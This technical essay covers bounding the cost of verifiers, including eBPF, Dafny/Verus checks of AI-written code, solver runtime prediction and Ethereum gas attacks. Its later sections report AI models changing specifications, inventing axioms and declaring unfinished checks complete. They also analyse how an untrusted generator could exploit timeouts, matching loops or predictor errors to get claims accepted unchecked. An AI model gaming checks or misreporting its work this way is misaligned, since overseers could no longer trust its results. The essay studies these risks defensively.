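The slot is live at instruction 3, because the program reads it if it jumps to instruction 5. On the path through instruction 4, nothing reads the slot again, so its contents no longer matter. The more slots the verifier can ignore in this way, the more states it can treat as equivalent.

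Function calls complicate the analysis because a function can pass the address of one of its own stack slots to another function, which may then read the slot. To find which slots the call reads, the verifier has to analyse the called function with the addresses it receives. *bpf: introduce forward arg-tracking dataflow analysis* (Zingerman, 2026) does this separately for each call that passes a stack address. If the called function passes stack addresses to a third function, the verifier analyses the third function again for each of those calls, and so on down the chain.

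Meta's *verifier_liveness_exp.c* (2026), a test in the kernel's source code, shows how quickly the verifier's work can grow. It contains a chain of eight functions, the longest chain that eBPF allows. Each of the first seven calls the next one 50 times, passing a different stack address each time, and the last does nothing. The verifier would analyse the second function 50 times, the third 2,500 times and the eighth 50^7 times, or about 780 billion. At one microsecond per analysis, the last function alone would take nine days. According to the file, the machine would actually run out of memory or suffer a soft lockup, in which kernel code occupies a processor for so long that other work can't run on it.

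The file describes the program as "perfectly valid" and gives its length as about 1,200 instructions, though a count gives 1,066. Both figures are well below even the 4,096-instruction limit for unprivileged users.

The million-instruction limit would not have helped, because it counts only instructions in the main walk through the program, and the liveness analysis runs before that walk. According to a comment in a draft by Starovoitov and Zingerman, the main pass will reject certain faulty stack accesses "later". The count would therefore still have been zero during the 780 billion analyses. If the main walk had come first, it would probably have stopped this program, since it also goes through static functions again at every call. It would have reached a million instructions within about a tenth of a second on an ordinary machine.

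Saving results for reuse would not reliably fix this. According to the comment in the test file, a program can pass a different address at each call so that no saved result fits. Storing 350 results might have been enough for this program, given the comment's figure of 50 distinct addresses per level. But a function can take up to five arguments, so a generator could multiply the combinations again by also passing addresses from earlier functions down the chain.

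The developers instead gave the liveness analysis its own limit. The 2026 change extended the analysis's kernel source file, Meta's *liveness.c* (2025), to count how many times the verifier starts to analyse a function. After 10,000 starts, the verifier refuses the program with a message that the analysis "exceeded complexity limit". The test passes only if the kernel refuses the program with that message.

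This limit was added during code review. Starovoitov and Zingerman's series went through four versions, the first dated 8 April 2026 and the last two 10 April. The changes listed between the third and fourth versions include a limit "to avoid exponential analysis time blowup for crafted programs", with the point credited to Starovoitov and to Sashiko, an automated reviewer. Starovoitov then merged the recursive analysis, its limit and the test together. The published history therefore gives no sign that a released kernel contained the analysis without the limit. The 780 billion calls come from a developers' demonstration, not from a reported attack.

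The new limit also seems to have caused few problems for honest users. In the results accompanying the merged version, the number of accepted programs stayed the same in three of the four collections and rose by one in Meta's.

Those results, however, count only the instructions processed in the main walk. The count for one of Cilium's programs fell from 60,911 to 20,962, but this leaves out the work of the liveness analysis that made the reduction possible. Most users probably still gain, because one extra analysis can save the verifier from checking many paths. But if developers judge a verifier by its counted work, any change that moves work into an uncounted stage will look like an improvement, and it can also open a way around the cap.

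The second limit also leaves some work uncounted, because it counts how often the verifier analyses a function, regardless of the function's length. In each analysis, the verifier goes through all the function's reachable instructions repeatedly until nothing changes, much as the old Java verifier did. Suppose four short functions form a chain that ends in a long fifth function. If three of them call the next function ten times and the other calls it nine times, the verifier can analyse the long function 9,000 times. If that function has 4,000 instructions, the analysis visits at least 36 million, compared with the million allowed in the main walk. This follows from the code, and the self-test does not measure it. The work is finite, and the kernel can let other tasks run between analyses, but administrators can load programs much longer than 4,000 instructions, which increases the work.

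## AI-written code checked by SMT solvers: timeouts in practice

The Java and eBPF verifiers follow fixed routines, so their developers can work out in advance how the work of checking grows. Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier), Verus (for Rust) and Nagini (for Python) prove richer properties, such as that a sorting function sorts correctly. They leave the search for a proof to an SMT solver.

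AI developers use SMT-based verifiers such as Dafny and Nagini to check what a model has written and, more recently, to train it. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher score. They base the score on what Dafny or Nagini can prove. Whether a check finishes in time depends on the program, how its author phrased the proof, and choices inside the solver that the author never sees.

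### From a function to a formula

Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, a paper about a new SMT solver, follow a short Verus function from source code to proof. The function returns a number at least as large as every element of a list. In simplified notation:

```
upper_bound(a):
    specification: on return, no element of a exceeds ub
    ub = 0
    for each position i in a:
        invariant: no element before position i exceeds ub
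        if a[i] > ub then ub = a[i]
    return ub
```

A loop invariant is a statement that must hold at the start of every iteration. Verus can't find it alone, so the programmer has to supply it. Invariants and similar hints are called proof annotations, and an AI model that writes verified code has to write them too.

Verus derives three obligations from this function: the invariant holds when the loop starts, each round preserves it, and it implies the specification when the loop ends. Each obligation becomes a separate query to the solver. For the second one, the query asks whether four statements can all be true at once:

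1. Position i is inside the list.
2. No element before position i exceeds ub.
3. new_ub is the larger of ub and a[i].
4. Some element at or before position i exceeds new_ub.

The first three describe one round of the loop, and the fourth requires the invariant to fail afterwards. If no values satisfy all four, the obligation holds.

The solver calls the position of the offending element k and considers two cases. If k is less than i, then a[k] is at most ub by statement 2, so it can't exceed new_ub. Otherwise k equals i, because no whole number lies between i and i + 1, and a[i] can't exceed new_ub either. Both cases contradict statement 4, so Verus reports the obligation as verified.

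The argument is short, but the query Verus generates for it is about 6,000 lines long. Verus adds a large set of general facts about vectors and other standard structures, and the solver has to find the few that are relevant.

Besides "verified", the tool can report a failure or a timeout. A failure does not always mean that the solver has refuted the obligation. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada, 2025) gives the example of a sequence whose elements are all even. The programmer correctly asserts that the element at position 3 is even. Under some settings, though, the solver never applies the general fact to position 3, and Verus reports a failure once the solver has no steps left to try. This report classes that result as "unknown", even though it arrives quickly.

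### Facts that keep generating facts

A statement about "every element" stands for an unlimited number of individual statements, so the solver needs a rule for choosing which ones to use. Verifiers use triggers, which are patterns attached to each general statement. When an expression in the query matches the pattern, the solver adds the corresponding individual statement. In the function above, the trigger for statement 2 is a lookup in the list, so when a[k] appears, the solver applies the statement to k.

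The copy may itself contain an expression that matches the trigger, which makes the solver produce another copy. When this repeats without end, it is called a matching loop. For example, if the fact is that every person's mother is a person, and its trigger is "is a person", then one person in the query leads the solver to add that person's mother, then the grandmother, and so on.

Some loops grow much faster. Verus's standard library contains the fact that joining two sequences s and t gives a sequence whose length is length(s) + length(t). Its trigger is the length of a joined sequence. Bai and colleagues point out that the fact has another possible trigger, which is any pair of lengths. Suppose a query with that trigger mentions the lengths of two sequences, a and b. The solver can pair them in four ways, as a+a, a+b, b+a and b+b, and each copy of the fact mentions the length of a new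 sequence. The query now mentions six lengths, which make 36 pairs:

| Round | Lengths mentioned afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | 2 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 38 |
| 3 | 1,446 |
| 4 | 2,090,918 |
| 5 | about 4.4 trillion |

With the library's own trigger, the solver copies the fact only for joined sequences already in the query. Each copy refers to the shorter parts of its sequence, so the copying stops.

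A solver caught in a loop may still find a contradiction early and finish. But if the proof is incomplete or the claim is false, the search continues until it reaches a time or resource limit.

Even useful facts can slow the solver down. Bai and colleagues took 49 facts about sequences, sets and similar collections that Dafny includes by default and Verus leaves out, and added them to four Verus projects. The projects then needed 2% to 9% fewer hints from the programmer, but about 2% of functions took twice as long to verify, and a few slowed down much more. One function in Splinter, a storage system, went from 34 to 669 milliseconds, and one in Anvil, a framework for software that manages clusters of machines, went from 3.5 to 43.6 seconds. With a 30-second limit, the Anvil function would have gone from verified to timed out, even though its behavior hadn't changed.

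The "tunable automation" in Verus lets programmers choose which extra facts the solver sees in each module, function or proof step. Verus can list the facts that a successful proof probably used, so a programmer can import a broad set, wait for the proof to succeed, and then delete the facts that aren't listed.

An honest generator could do the same trimming before submitting. An untrusted one can instead add imports and define new general facts with triggers it chooses, because the submission contains both. The fact about lengths is true and has a proof, so a filter that looks for false assumptions would let it through with either trigger. Bai and colleagues did not test deliberate misuse, but the table above suggests that one badly chosen line would be enough.

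### Products and cases

SMT solvers have complete methods for linear arithmetic, in which a formula may add unknowns, compare them and multiply them by fixed numbers. Multiplying two unknowns makes the problem nonlinear. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide every nonlinear question about whole numbers, so solvers rely on rules of thumb for these problems.

For example, suppose a query states that a ≤ b and 0 ≤ c, and the goal is a·c ≤ b·c. A linear method treats a·c and b·c as unrelated unknowns, so it cannot prove the goal. The proof requires multiplying b − a ≥ 0 by c ≥ 0. This step is obvious to a person, but a solver has to find the right pair among all the inequalities in the query. Twenty inequalities have 210 products of two and 1,540 products of three, and each product can introduce new terms. The wide multiplications in cryptographic code produce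 many such queries.

Case splits are the other common cause of excessive solver work. The proof for `upper_bound` depends on two yes-or-no questions, whether k comes before i and whether a[i] exceeds ub, so the solver has at most four combinations to consider. With n independent questions, there are 2^n combinations.

Solvers avoid most of these combinations by learning from contradictions. If a query has 30 such questions and the answers to four of them cause a contradiction, the solver records those four answers and never tries them together again. This rules out 2^26 combinations, about 67 million, in one step. The method helps little when every contradiction depends on every answer. In the eBPF example with 19 random coins, the total depends on all the coins, so a solver that considers them one by one may learn almost nothing from each combination it rules out.

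### Harmless edits, different results

A solver constantly makes logically arbitrary choices, such as which fact to use or which case to try first. Renaming a variable or reordering two statements can change those choices, and a proof that took a second may then time out. Researchers call this proof instability. Mariposa, a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, measured it, and a 2024 follow-up called Shake identified irrelevant facts in the query as one of the causes. The thousands of lines that Verus adds to each query can therefore make proofs less stable as well as slower.

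One experiment by Bai and colleagues comes close to measuring how often renaming alone breaks a proof, though they didn't measure that directly. In IronKV, a key-value store, they set Verus to use every valid trigger for 206 of the 261 general statements. Triggers guide the solver's search without changing what a statement means. The project then needed 12% fewer hints, and only one proof broke. In the larger projects, the same change made many proofs fail.

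The solver's own settings have similar effects. Shah and colleagues report that performance fell on many benchmarks when the solver first guessed "false" instead of "true" for each new yes-or-no question. A small change to how their solver labels groups of equal terms let it solve 9.9% more Verus queries within a minute.

In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to write and verify 37 algorithms, mostly from graph theory. They warn that a program can fail verification even when each of its obligations verifies in isolation. Their procedure therefore has one step for proving the obligations separately and another for making the complete file pass.

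Solver instability gives generators a reason to resubmit the same program with trivial changes, because one version may verify after another times out. Ma and colleagues reuse saved results when a model submits an identical program during the same training step. Changing a name is probably enough to get around this, and each new variant can use the full time limit again. It is therefore necessary to limit how much checking one generator can request, as well as the time spent on each check.

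### Seconds and steps

Longer limits rescue some proofs, at a steep price. Shah and colleagues ran their solver, Sundance, and three others on 4,086 Verus queries that they had set aside during development:

| Solver | Solved within 10 seconds | Solved within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sundance | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| cvc5 | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| Z3, writing out proofs | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Alt-Ergo | 77.4% | 82.8% |

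All the queries came from projects already verified with Z3, the solver that Verus and Dafny normally use. The developers had, in effect, adjusted their proofs until Z3 accepted them. Z3 without proof output therefore solves nearly all the queries, and almost every unsolved query in the table is a legitimate proof obligation that another solver or setting can settle.

On 1,000 of these queries, raising cvc5's time limit from 10 to 60 seconds settles 48 more. If the remaining 47 all run to the new limit, they waste an extra 2,350 seconds, or about 49 seconds for each additional proof.

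Sundance addresses a different problem, which is that existing solvers are large and hard to understand. It has 13,612 lines of code, compared with 519,367 for Z3, and supports the features that 91.3% of the Verus queries need. It also produces a checkable proof whenever it verifies an obligation, much as SAT solvers produce certificates. A smaller solver should make it easier to see why a proof timed out, though Sundance still has timeouts at a 60-second limit.

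Ma and colleagues set their time limits in seconds and describe their checking environment as deterministic apart from timeouts. Z3 can count its internal steps instead, and both Dafny and Verus can limit that count. This limit works like the instruction limit in eBPF.

A resource limit lets other people repeat a result. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, present CryptoProver, a system in which an AI agent writes proofs for existing cryptographic code. They rechecked its proof of the curve25519-dalek library on a clean installation. All 2,031 checks passed at Verus's default resource limit, so anyone with the same version should see the same result.

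Ma and colleagues allow Nagini 90 seconds and Dafny only 30 because Nagini translates each program into another verification language and needs a Java Virtual Machine to run. A limit on solver steps would not cover that translation, just as eBPF's instruction limit did not cover the verifier's liveness analysis.

Dafny and Verus let programmers raise the step limit for a single function with an annotation in the source file. This helps an honest author with a hard proof, but it also means the configured limit is not a hard cap on untrusted code. CryptoProver runs eight automatic integrity checks on the agent's work, but as Sun and colleagues define them, none looks for such an annotation. The checks protect soundness, which a raised limit doesn't threaten.

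A service can close both gaps by putting a time limit and a memory limit around the whole verification process. Ma and colleagues do this by running each check in a separate sandbox, so a program that sends the solver into an endless search can't disturb other checks. Wesselink and colleagues limit the time per obligation, the memory per solver process and the number of parallel processes. All their concurrent runs also share one memory allowance. If a step limit applies inside these outer limits, the time limit should rarely determine the result.

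### Splitting a proof that runs too long

Giving the solver more time does not always help. Sun and colleagues ran CryptoProver with two Claude models on curve25519-dalek, and both models got stuck on the same proof obligation. A larger solver budget made no difference, but both models proved the obligation by splitting the proof into smaller statements.

Splitting a proof works because the search grows faster than the size of the problem. A proof with 20 independent yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 combinations. Using an intermediate statement to divide it into two proofs with ten questions each reduces the total to 2,048. That statement is hard to find because it has to be strong enough for the second half to rely on and weak enough for the first half to prove.

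*Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos, 2026) presents ProofSaX, a tool that automates part of this for Dafny. In one example, library patrons borrow and return books, and nobody may hold more than one book at a time. To prove that every step preserves this rule, ProofSaX makes one proof for borrowing and another for returning. If the first passes, the tool can concentrate on the second, then combine the two into an ordinary Dafny proof.

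ProofSaX also tries out missing hints, and the number it adds to each query affects its speed. Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos generated 1,024 candidate hints for one proof. Testing each hint separately took too many queries, while adding them all at once made the solver's search explode. Batches of 64 were fastest overall.

When one necessary hint was deleted from finished proofs, the tool repaired 86 of 103. When every hint was deleted, it recovered only 8 of 49. Despite the name "sharding", the two splitting methods contributed to only 6 and 5 repairs, whereas calling an existing lemma contributed to 42 and revealing a hidden definition to 38.

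Repairs took between one minute and two hours on machines that could check 200 proofs in parallel. At full use, a two-hour repair takes 400 processor-hours to find one missing hint. A service that accepts work from strangers should leave the search for missing hints to the generator and check only the finished proof.

Checking also needs a limit on total time, because a limit on each proof doesn't limit the whole submission, just as Java's limit on method size doesn't limit the size of a whole program. A submission split into 1,000 lemmas, each taking just under a 30-second limit, takes more than eight hours to check.

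CryptoProver's retry policy raises the cap on rounds and time for the next attempt when its agent reports that a target is too complicated without further splitting. That is reasonable for a developer's own agent, but it would let an untrusted generator increase its own budget by making the same report.

### What training rewards when a check times out

In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, a model receives a specification and writes both the code and the proof annotations. It has 20 turns to run the verifier, read the errors, revise and submit. A check that reaches the 30- or 90-second limit counts as a failure to verify, so the training environment rejects by default.

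The strict rule did not prevent learning. The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, improved from solving 66.1% of unseen tasks to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof, which is based on real changes to Python projects.

Checking was also not the bottleneck. A training step on DafnyBench took about an hour, with just over half spent on updating the model, about a third on generating text, and roughly a sixth on everything else, including verification. Shortening the time limit did not shorten the step, because the verifier runs while the model is still generating other attempts.

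That result is for models that earned points by finishing proofs. Each step used up to 256 attempts of up to 20 turns. At that maximum, one timeout per turn would take about 43 hours of machine time per step with Dafny and 128 hours with Nagini. More machines could handle the work, but they would cost money.

Ma and colleagues give an unfinished proof partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how many obligations the verifier reports as failed. A program that doesn't compile produces no such reports, which would look like a perfect result, so they set its score to 0. A check that stops at the time limit also needs a score of 0, because if it stopped before reporting any failures, scoring code that only counts reports would give it the highest score available to an unfinished proof.

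The effect of different rules can be worked out from the training method. It takes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divides by the standard deviation. A positive result makes similar outputs more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose that one of eight attempts verifies and scores 1, five fail and score 0, and two time out:

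| Rule for timeouts | Verified | Failed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| score 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| leave out of the group | +2.24 | −0.45 | no effect |
| score 0.5 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |

Giving timeouts half credit directly trains the model to produce them. Leaving them out of the score makes a timeout safer than a failure for a model that can't find the proof. It also inflates the reported success rate, in this case from one in eight to one in six. If the five failures had timed out too, the rate would be 100%.

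Ma and colleagues saw this kind of drift with a different neutral outcome, ending an attempt without submitting anything. Early in training, most submissions score near zero, so a model loses nothing by never submitting. Without a penalty, the share of attempts with no submission rose over the first 20 steps. Ma and colleagues now score such attempts at −1.5, which is lower than the score for any honest attempt.

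Scoring a timeout as 0 removes the advantage of timing out over failing, but it doesn't score a quick failure higher than a slow one. A small penalty for each second of checking would do that, though it would also push models away from programs whose proofs are genuinely hard.

### Easy to prove, slow to run

Models already face some pressure to choose code that is easy to prove correct, and that choice may be worse for the people who run the code. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) had an AI system solve programming-contest problems in Dafny. The system submits a program, uses the verifier's errors to revise it and tries again, up to 20 times. It produced verified solutions to 56.4% of 250 problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5.

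Breen and colleagues then translated the verified programs into Python and ran them on the contest's original tests, which limit time and memory:

| Difficulty | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of these 127 programs gave a wrong answer, but 89 of them exceeded a limit. The specifications described the correct output but set no bound on the work needed to produce it.

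Code that is easy to verify can be slow to run. For example, each Fibonacci number is usually defined as the sum of the previous two. A program that copies this definition is very easy to verify because the code and the specification are the same, but it takes about 40 billion function calls to compute the 50th number. A loop needs only about 50 iterations, but its author has to write an invariant and the solver has to prove it.

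The experiment doesn't show how many of the 89 programs were slow for this reason, because Dafny's sets and maps can run more slowly in Python than Python's own, and Breen and colleagues could only partly correct for that. Still, a service that verifies programs and then runs them needs a separate limit on running time, or the long computations will move from the verifier to the machine that runs the programs.

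### Do models exhaust their verifiers?

Models exploit weaknesses in verification when doing so helps get a result accepted. Ma and colleagues found that, before training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench changed the specification, although the instructions forbade it. With a penalty in place, the share fell to almost zero for the largest model. In one attempt where the specification was impossible to satisfy, the model inserted an unproved assumption, received a penalty, and then considered whether rewording the assumption would get it past the check.

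Sun and colleagues found similar behaviour in an early version of CryptoProver, which relied on written instructions for most of its rules. The agent reported proving 97.1% of the library's obligations. An audit found that 11 of its proofs depended on axioms it had invented, and that 5 others broke proofs elsewhere.

In a later comparison, a model doing the same task without CryptoProver's controls declared the work complete and ended the session while the check of the whole library was still running. The result contained five compiler errors and two verification errors. A service that accepted the model's report would have treated an unfinished check as a success, even without anyone slowing the verifier down.

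All of these shortcuts led to false claims of success, but none is a documented case of a model exhausting its verifier's resources, either on purpose or because training had rewarded timeouts. That risk is inferred from how the scoring works and how readily models have found other shortcuts.

Such behaviour should be easier to spot over the course of training than in a single submission, because a growing share of checks would time out on tasks with short known proofs. Ma and colleagues chart the numbers of turns and submissions, response length, audit failure rate and output variety during training, but not the share of checks that time out.

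## Predicting checking cost in advance: solver runtime models and Ethereum gas prices

A verification service with a long queue could serve most of its users sooner if it knew how long each check would take. Triage means deciding, before full checking, how much to check each output and in what order. It relies on a cost predictor, which may be a formula, a price table or a learned model. Such predictors can be fairly accurate on honest submissions, but an untrusted generator controls their input and can benefit from a wrong estimate.

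### Learning from past runs

No single SAT solver is fastest on every formula, which gave researchers a practical reason to predict running times. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that contains several solvers, estimates how well each would do on a new formula and uses the estimates to choose between them. An early version won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. If the program chooses the wrong solver, the only harm is a longer running time.

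The estimates come from empirical hardness models. To build one, researchers run a solver on many formulas and record the times. They describe each formula by a list of numbers, its features, and fit a function that turns the features into an estimated time. *GraphBench* (2025), a set of tests for models that learn from graphs, includes this small formula:

```
(a or not b or c) and (a or b or not c) and (a or c)
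```

Each bracketed group is a clause. The formula has three variables and three clauses, a ratio of one to one. Variable a appears in every clause, never with a "not", and b appears in two. Other features describe a graph that links variables that share a clause. The most informative features can come from probing, which means running a solver briefly and recording how far it gets.

The function predicts the logarithm of the solver's runtime because runtimes vary so widely. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) report in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* that the runtimes of one solver, Minisat, varied by almost six orders of magnitude on a mixed set of competition formulas. Measured in seconds, estimating 3,500 for a 3,600-second run is a bigger error than estimating 90 for a one-second run. On a log scale, the second error is far bigger because the estimate is off by a factor of 90.

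Hutter and colleagues compared six kinds of model on 11 algorithms and 35 collections of problems, and random forests did best overall. A decision tree sorts formulas by yes-or-no questions about their features, then predicts the average log time of the training formulas that ended up in the same group. A random forest averages many such trees. On the mixed competition formulas, its typical error was 0.47 on a base-10 log scale, or a factor of just under three. The size of the error depended on the solver as well as the formulas:

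| Formulas | Minisat | SPEAR | CryptoMinisat |
|---|---|---|---|
| software verification | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| hardware verification | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| industrial, from competitions | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.2 |

The figures are factors converted from the log errors. Runtimes on the same software-verification formulas were easy to predict for Minisat and much harder to predict for CryptoMinisat, so a service would have to retrain its model whenever it changed solvers.

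Hutter and colleagues stopped any training run that reached an hour of processor time and, like most researchers before them, recorded it as taking one hour. A formula that needs 61 minutes therefore gets the same recorded time as one that needs 61 years. A random forest predicts by averaging the times in its training data, so it can't predict more than an hour. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, can treat a stopped run as taking "at least an hour" instead, and this improved their random forests. But it can't recover how much longer the run would have taken, which is what a service most needs to know about a submission that is slow to check.

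### Unfamiliar formulas

These error figures come from cross-validation. The researchers split each collection of formulas into ten parts, trained the runtime model on nine and tested it on the tenth, so the test formulas were new to the model but similar in kind to the training formulas. A new AI model that writes proofs in its own style may produce formulas unlike any in the training set, and the cross-validated error doesn't predict how accurate the runtime model will be on those.

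In one extreme case, a linear model's error on a mixed set of optimisation problems came to 270 million on the log scale, where an error of 1 means a factor of ten. Hutter and colleagues traced this to a single problem. Random forests avoid such errors because their predictions can't go beyond the range of their training data, but this also makes them underestimate runtimes longer than any in that data.

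Computing the features can itself be slow. For one collection of travelling-salesperson problems, which ask for the shortest route through a list of cities, the full feature set took up to 559 seconds to compute. When a feature was missing, for instance because of a timeout, Hutter and colleagues filled in the average value. That is reasonable for occasional failures, but a generator could exploit it to make an unusual formula look ordinary. Triage therefore needs its own hard cap, for the same reason that the eBPF verifier's liveness analysis did.

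*GraphBench* provides a much larger data set for the same task, with 11 solvers and more than 100,000 formulas. One earlier study that used graphs to choose solvers had only 3,000 formulas, all synthetic. *GraphBench* also warns that solver runtimes are noisy, because solvers make random choices. It covers only SAT solvers, so it can't show how well one could predict how long a check will take in Dafny, Verus or Lean.

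For SMT solvers, the instability described earlier limits how well any such model can predict running times. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) measured how much running times vary between equivalent versions of a query, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Instability was significant in all three software domains studied, and it was greater for queries that took longer on average.

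Suppose three orderings of the same statements take 2, 20 and 200 seconds. A model whose features ignore order must give all three the same estimate. The best estimate on a log scale is 20 seconds, which is off by a factor of ten for two of them. More training data can't remove that error. Evans and colleagues suggest restructuring queries into forms that tend to run fast, instead of aiming only for consistent times. A service that rewrote every query into one standard form would also stop generators from changing the running time by renaming or reordering.

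Simple features can fail to capture how hard a formula is to solve. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) compares formulas with nearly the same density (the number of clauses per variable). The effort that Glucose, a SAT solver, spent on them differed by a factor of 51. A runtime model based on size and density would have given them almost the same estimate. The paper also tested whether three large language models could tell if such formulas were satisfiable, and found that the formulas that were hard for Glucose weren't consistently harder for the language models. A logically irrelevant change to the wording sharply altered one language model's answers. The experiment didn't test cost estimates, but it gives little reason to trust a language model's impression of how hard a formula is.

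### Profiting from a wrong estimate

Some obligations look quick to check but turn out to be slow. If the service runs quick-looking obligations first or without a limit, a slow one from the generator delays everyone else.

Overestimating how long an obligation will take to check can be more dangerous. Suppose a service checks everything with a predicted time under ten minutes, but checks only one in 20 of the rest, chosen at random, and accepts the others unchecked. A generator with a false claim can pad its submission until the prediction passes ten minutes. The claim then has a 95% chance of being accepted unchecked, even though the check might have taken only seconds.

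A generator can find large prediction errors without knowing how the predictor works. Suppose a service's log10 errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, close to the 0.47 that Hutter and colleagues measured. A generator writes 1,000 variants of a program that all get the same prediction, times them on its own copy of the verifier, and keeps the slowest. The largest of 1,000 values from a normal curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.6 on the log scale. The slowest variant therefore takes about 40 times (10^1.6) as long as predicted.

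| Variants tried | Actual time of the slowest, as a multiple of its prediction |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 6 |
| 100 | about 17 |
| 1,000 | about 40 |
| 1,000,000 | about 260 |

By the same reasoning, the most overestimated of 1,000 variants would take about a fortieth of what was predicted. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but variants of one program would probably share part of their error, leaving less to gain from choosing between them.

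The search also takes work. If the prediction is ten seconds, timing all 1,000 variants takes more than five hours of machine time, and the slowest variant occupies the service for less than seven minutes. The generator makes the service do more work than the search took only if it can send that variant repeatedly, as with Crosby and Wallach's colliding strings, perhaps with small changes that don't affect the slow part. Even without an attacker, 1,000 honest submissions would probably include one equally large prediction error, so a scheduler has to handle such errors.

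A generator with a copy of the predictor could search faster, since it could select variants with a suitable prediction before timing any of them. Hutter and colleagues list a harmless use of the same method, in which researchers use a hardness model to adjust a benchmark generator until it produces hard problems.

### Ethereum's price table

Since its launch, Ethereum has defended against untrusted code by predicting how much computation the code will need, and attackers have exploited errors in those predictions. Anyone can submit small programs called smart contracts, and every computer on the network, called a node, re-runs them when it checks a block.

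Ethereum predicts the cost of running a program from a table that prices each instruction in units of gas, and the sender pays a fee for the total. *Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) gives the example of a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the answer. Loading each of the two numbers and the storage address costs 3 gas, the multiplication costs 5 and the storage costs 20,000, for a total of 20,014. Each transaction also costs a flat 21,000 gas.

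Each Ethereum block has a gas limit that a transaction can't raise. This is similar to the instruction limit in eBPF, except that gas gives instructions different weights. The gas limit bounds running time only as well as those weights predict it, so if a weight is too low, a block can stay within the limit and still take far too long to run.

It is hard to set gas prices that match the resources each instruction uses. *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (2017) points out that the code behind a single instruction can follow several paths, each using different amounts of resources, so the paper's measurement framework has to explore them all. Resource use also depends on the machine and on what it has recently read from disk.

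### The attacks of 2016

In September 2016, an attacker flooded Ethereum with transactions that repeatedly ran EXTCODESIZE, an instruction that reports the size of another contract's code. Each run cost 20 gas, so a sender could run it about 1,500 times for less than a US cent. To execute it, a node had to look for the contract on disk. The Ethereum Foundation (2021) explains that finding one account takes eight or nine database lookups, and each lookup can involve several disk operations. The lookup keys are effectively random, which is the worst case for a database.

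Perez and Livshits later replayed these transactions on a cloud machine that met the usual requirements for an Ethereum node. Each took about 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. During the attack, the network produced blocks at less than half its normal rate, and the time between blocks peaked at more than 30 seconds.

Another attack soon used an instruction called SUICIDE, which deletes a contract and sends its remaining money to an address of the sender's choice. If the address didn't exist, Ethereum created it. The instruction itself was free, so the attacker could fill the nodes' memory with huge numbers of empty accounts for very little money.

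On 22 September, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) suggested raising the price of instructions that read account data to at least 500 gas. Changing prices required a hard fork, an upgrade that changes the rules for the whole network. Miners could lower the block gas limit without a hard fork, and in October the Ethereum Foundation (2016) advised them to reduce it temporarily to 500,000. The lower limit reduced the damage before the prices changed, but it also left less room for legitimate transactions.

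Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, set out the new prices:

| Instruction | Purpose | Old gas cost | New gas cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXTCODESIZE | get the size of a contract's code | 20 | 700 |
| BALANCE | get an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| SLOAD | read a contract's stored data | 50 | 200 |
| CALL | run another contract | 40 | 700 |
| SELFDESTRUCT (formerly SUICIDE) | delete a contract | 0 | 5,000 |

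SELFDESTRUCT cost a further 25,000 gas if it created a new account. Buterin based the prices partly on how much data a node would have to read, aiming for at most 8 MB per block. He also recommended a block limit of 5.5 million gas, so that raising the prices wouldn't reduce the number of ordinary transactions the network could handle. Ignoring other charges, 5.5 million gas would have paid for 275,000 uses of EXTCODESIZE at the old price and fewer than 8,000 at the new one.

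The upgrade took effect in October 2016. *EIP-608* (Beregszaszi, 2017) lists "Anti-DoS" as one of the upgrade's names. A second fork was to remove the empty accounts.

The longer wrong gas prices stay in use, the more honest users' software depends on them. Before the upgrade, many contracts calculated how much gas to pass on by subtracting exactly 40, the old cost of a call. They would have stopped working at the new price, so the upgrade also changed what happens when a contract tries to pass on more gas than it has.

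### Searching for underpriced code

The 2016 attackers used a few badly priced instructions. Perez and Livshits asked whether a program could find slow combinations automatically, at the prices in force in 2019. They began by running more than two months of real transactions from 2018 and timing the instructions. Even simple arithmetic was uneven:

| Instruction | Gas cost | Average time (nanoseconds) |
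|---|---|---|
| addition | 3 | 82 |
| multiplication | 5 | 97 |
| division | 5 | 476 |
| exponentiation | about 51 | 288 |

Division cost the same amount of gas as multiplication but took about five times as long. Exponentiation cost ten times as much as division but ran faster. Gas prices matched running time even less closely for instructions that read from disk. BLOCKHASH, which looks up an identifier for a recent block, cost 20 gas and took 768 microseconds on average, about 1,400 times as long per unit of gas as addition.

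Running time also depended on what the machine had in memory. Large contracts ran 24 to 33 times faster when the operating system already had their data in its cache. After about 16 full blocks of other work, the cached data was gone and the same code was slow again, so no fixed price can be right in both cases.

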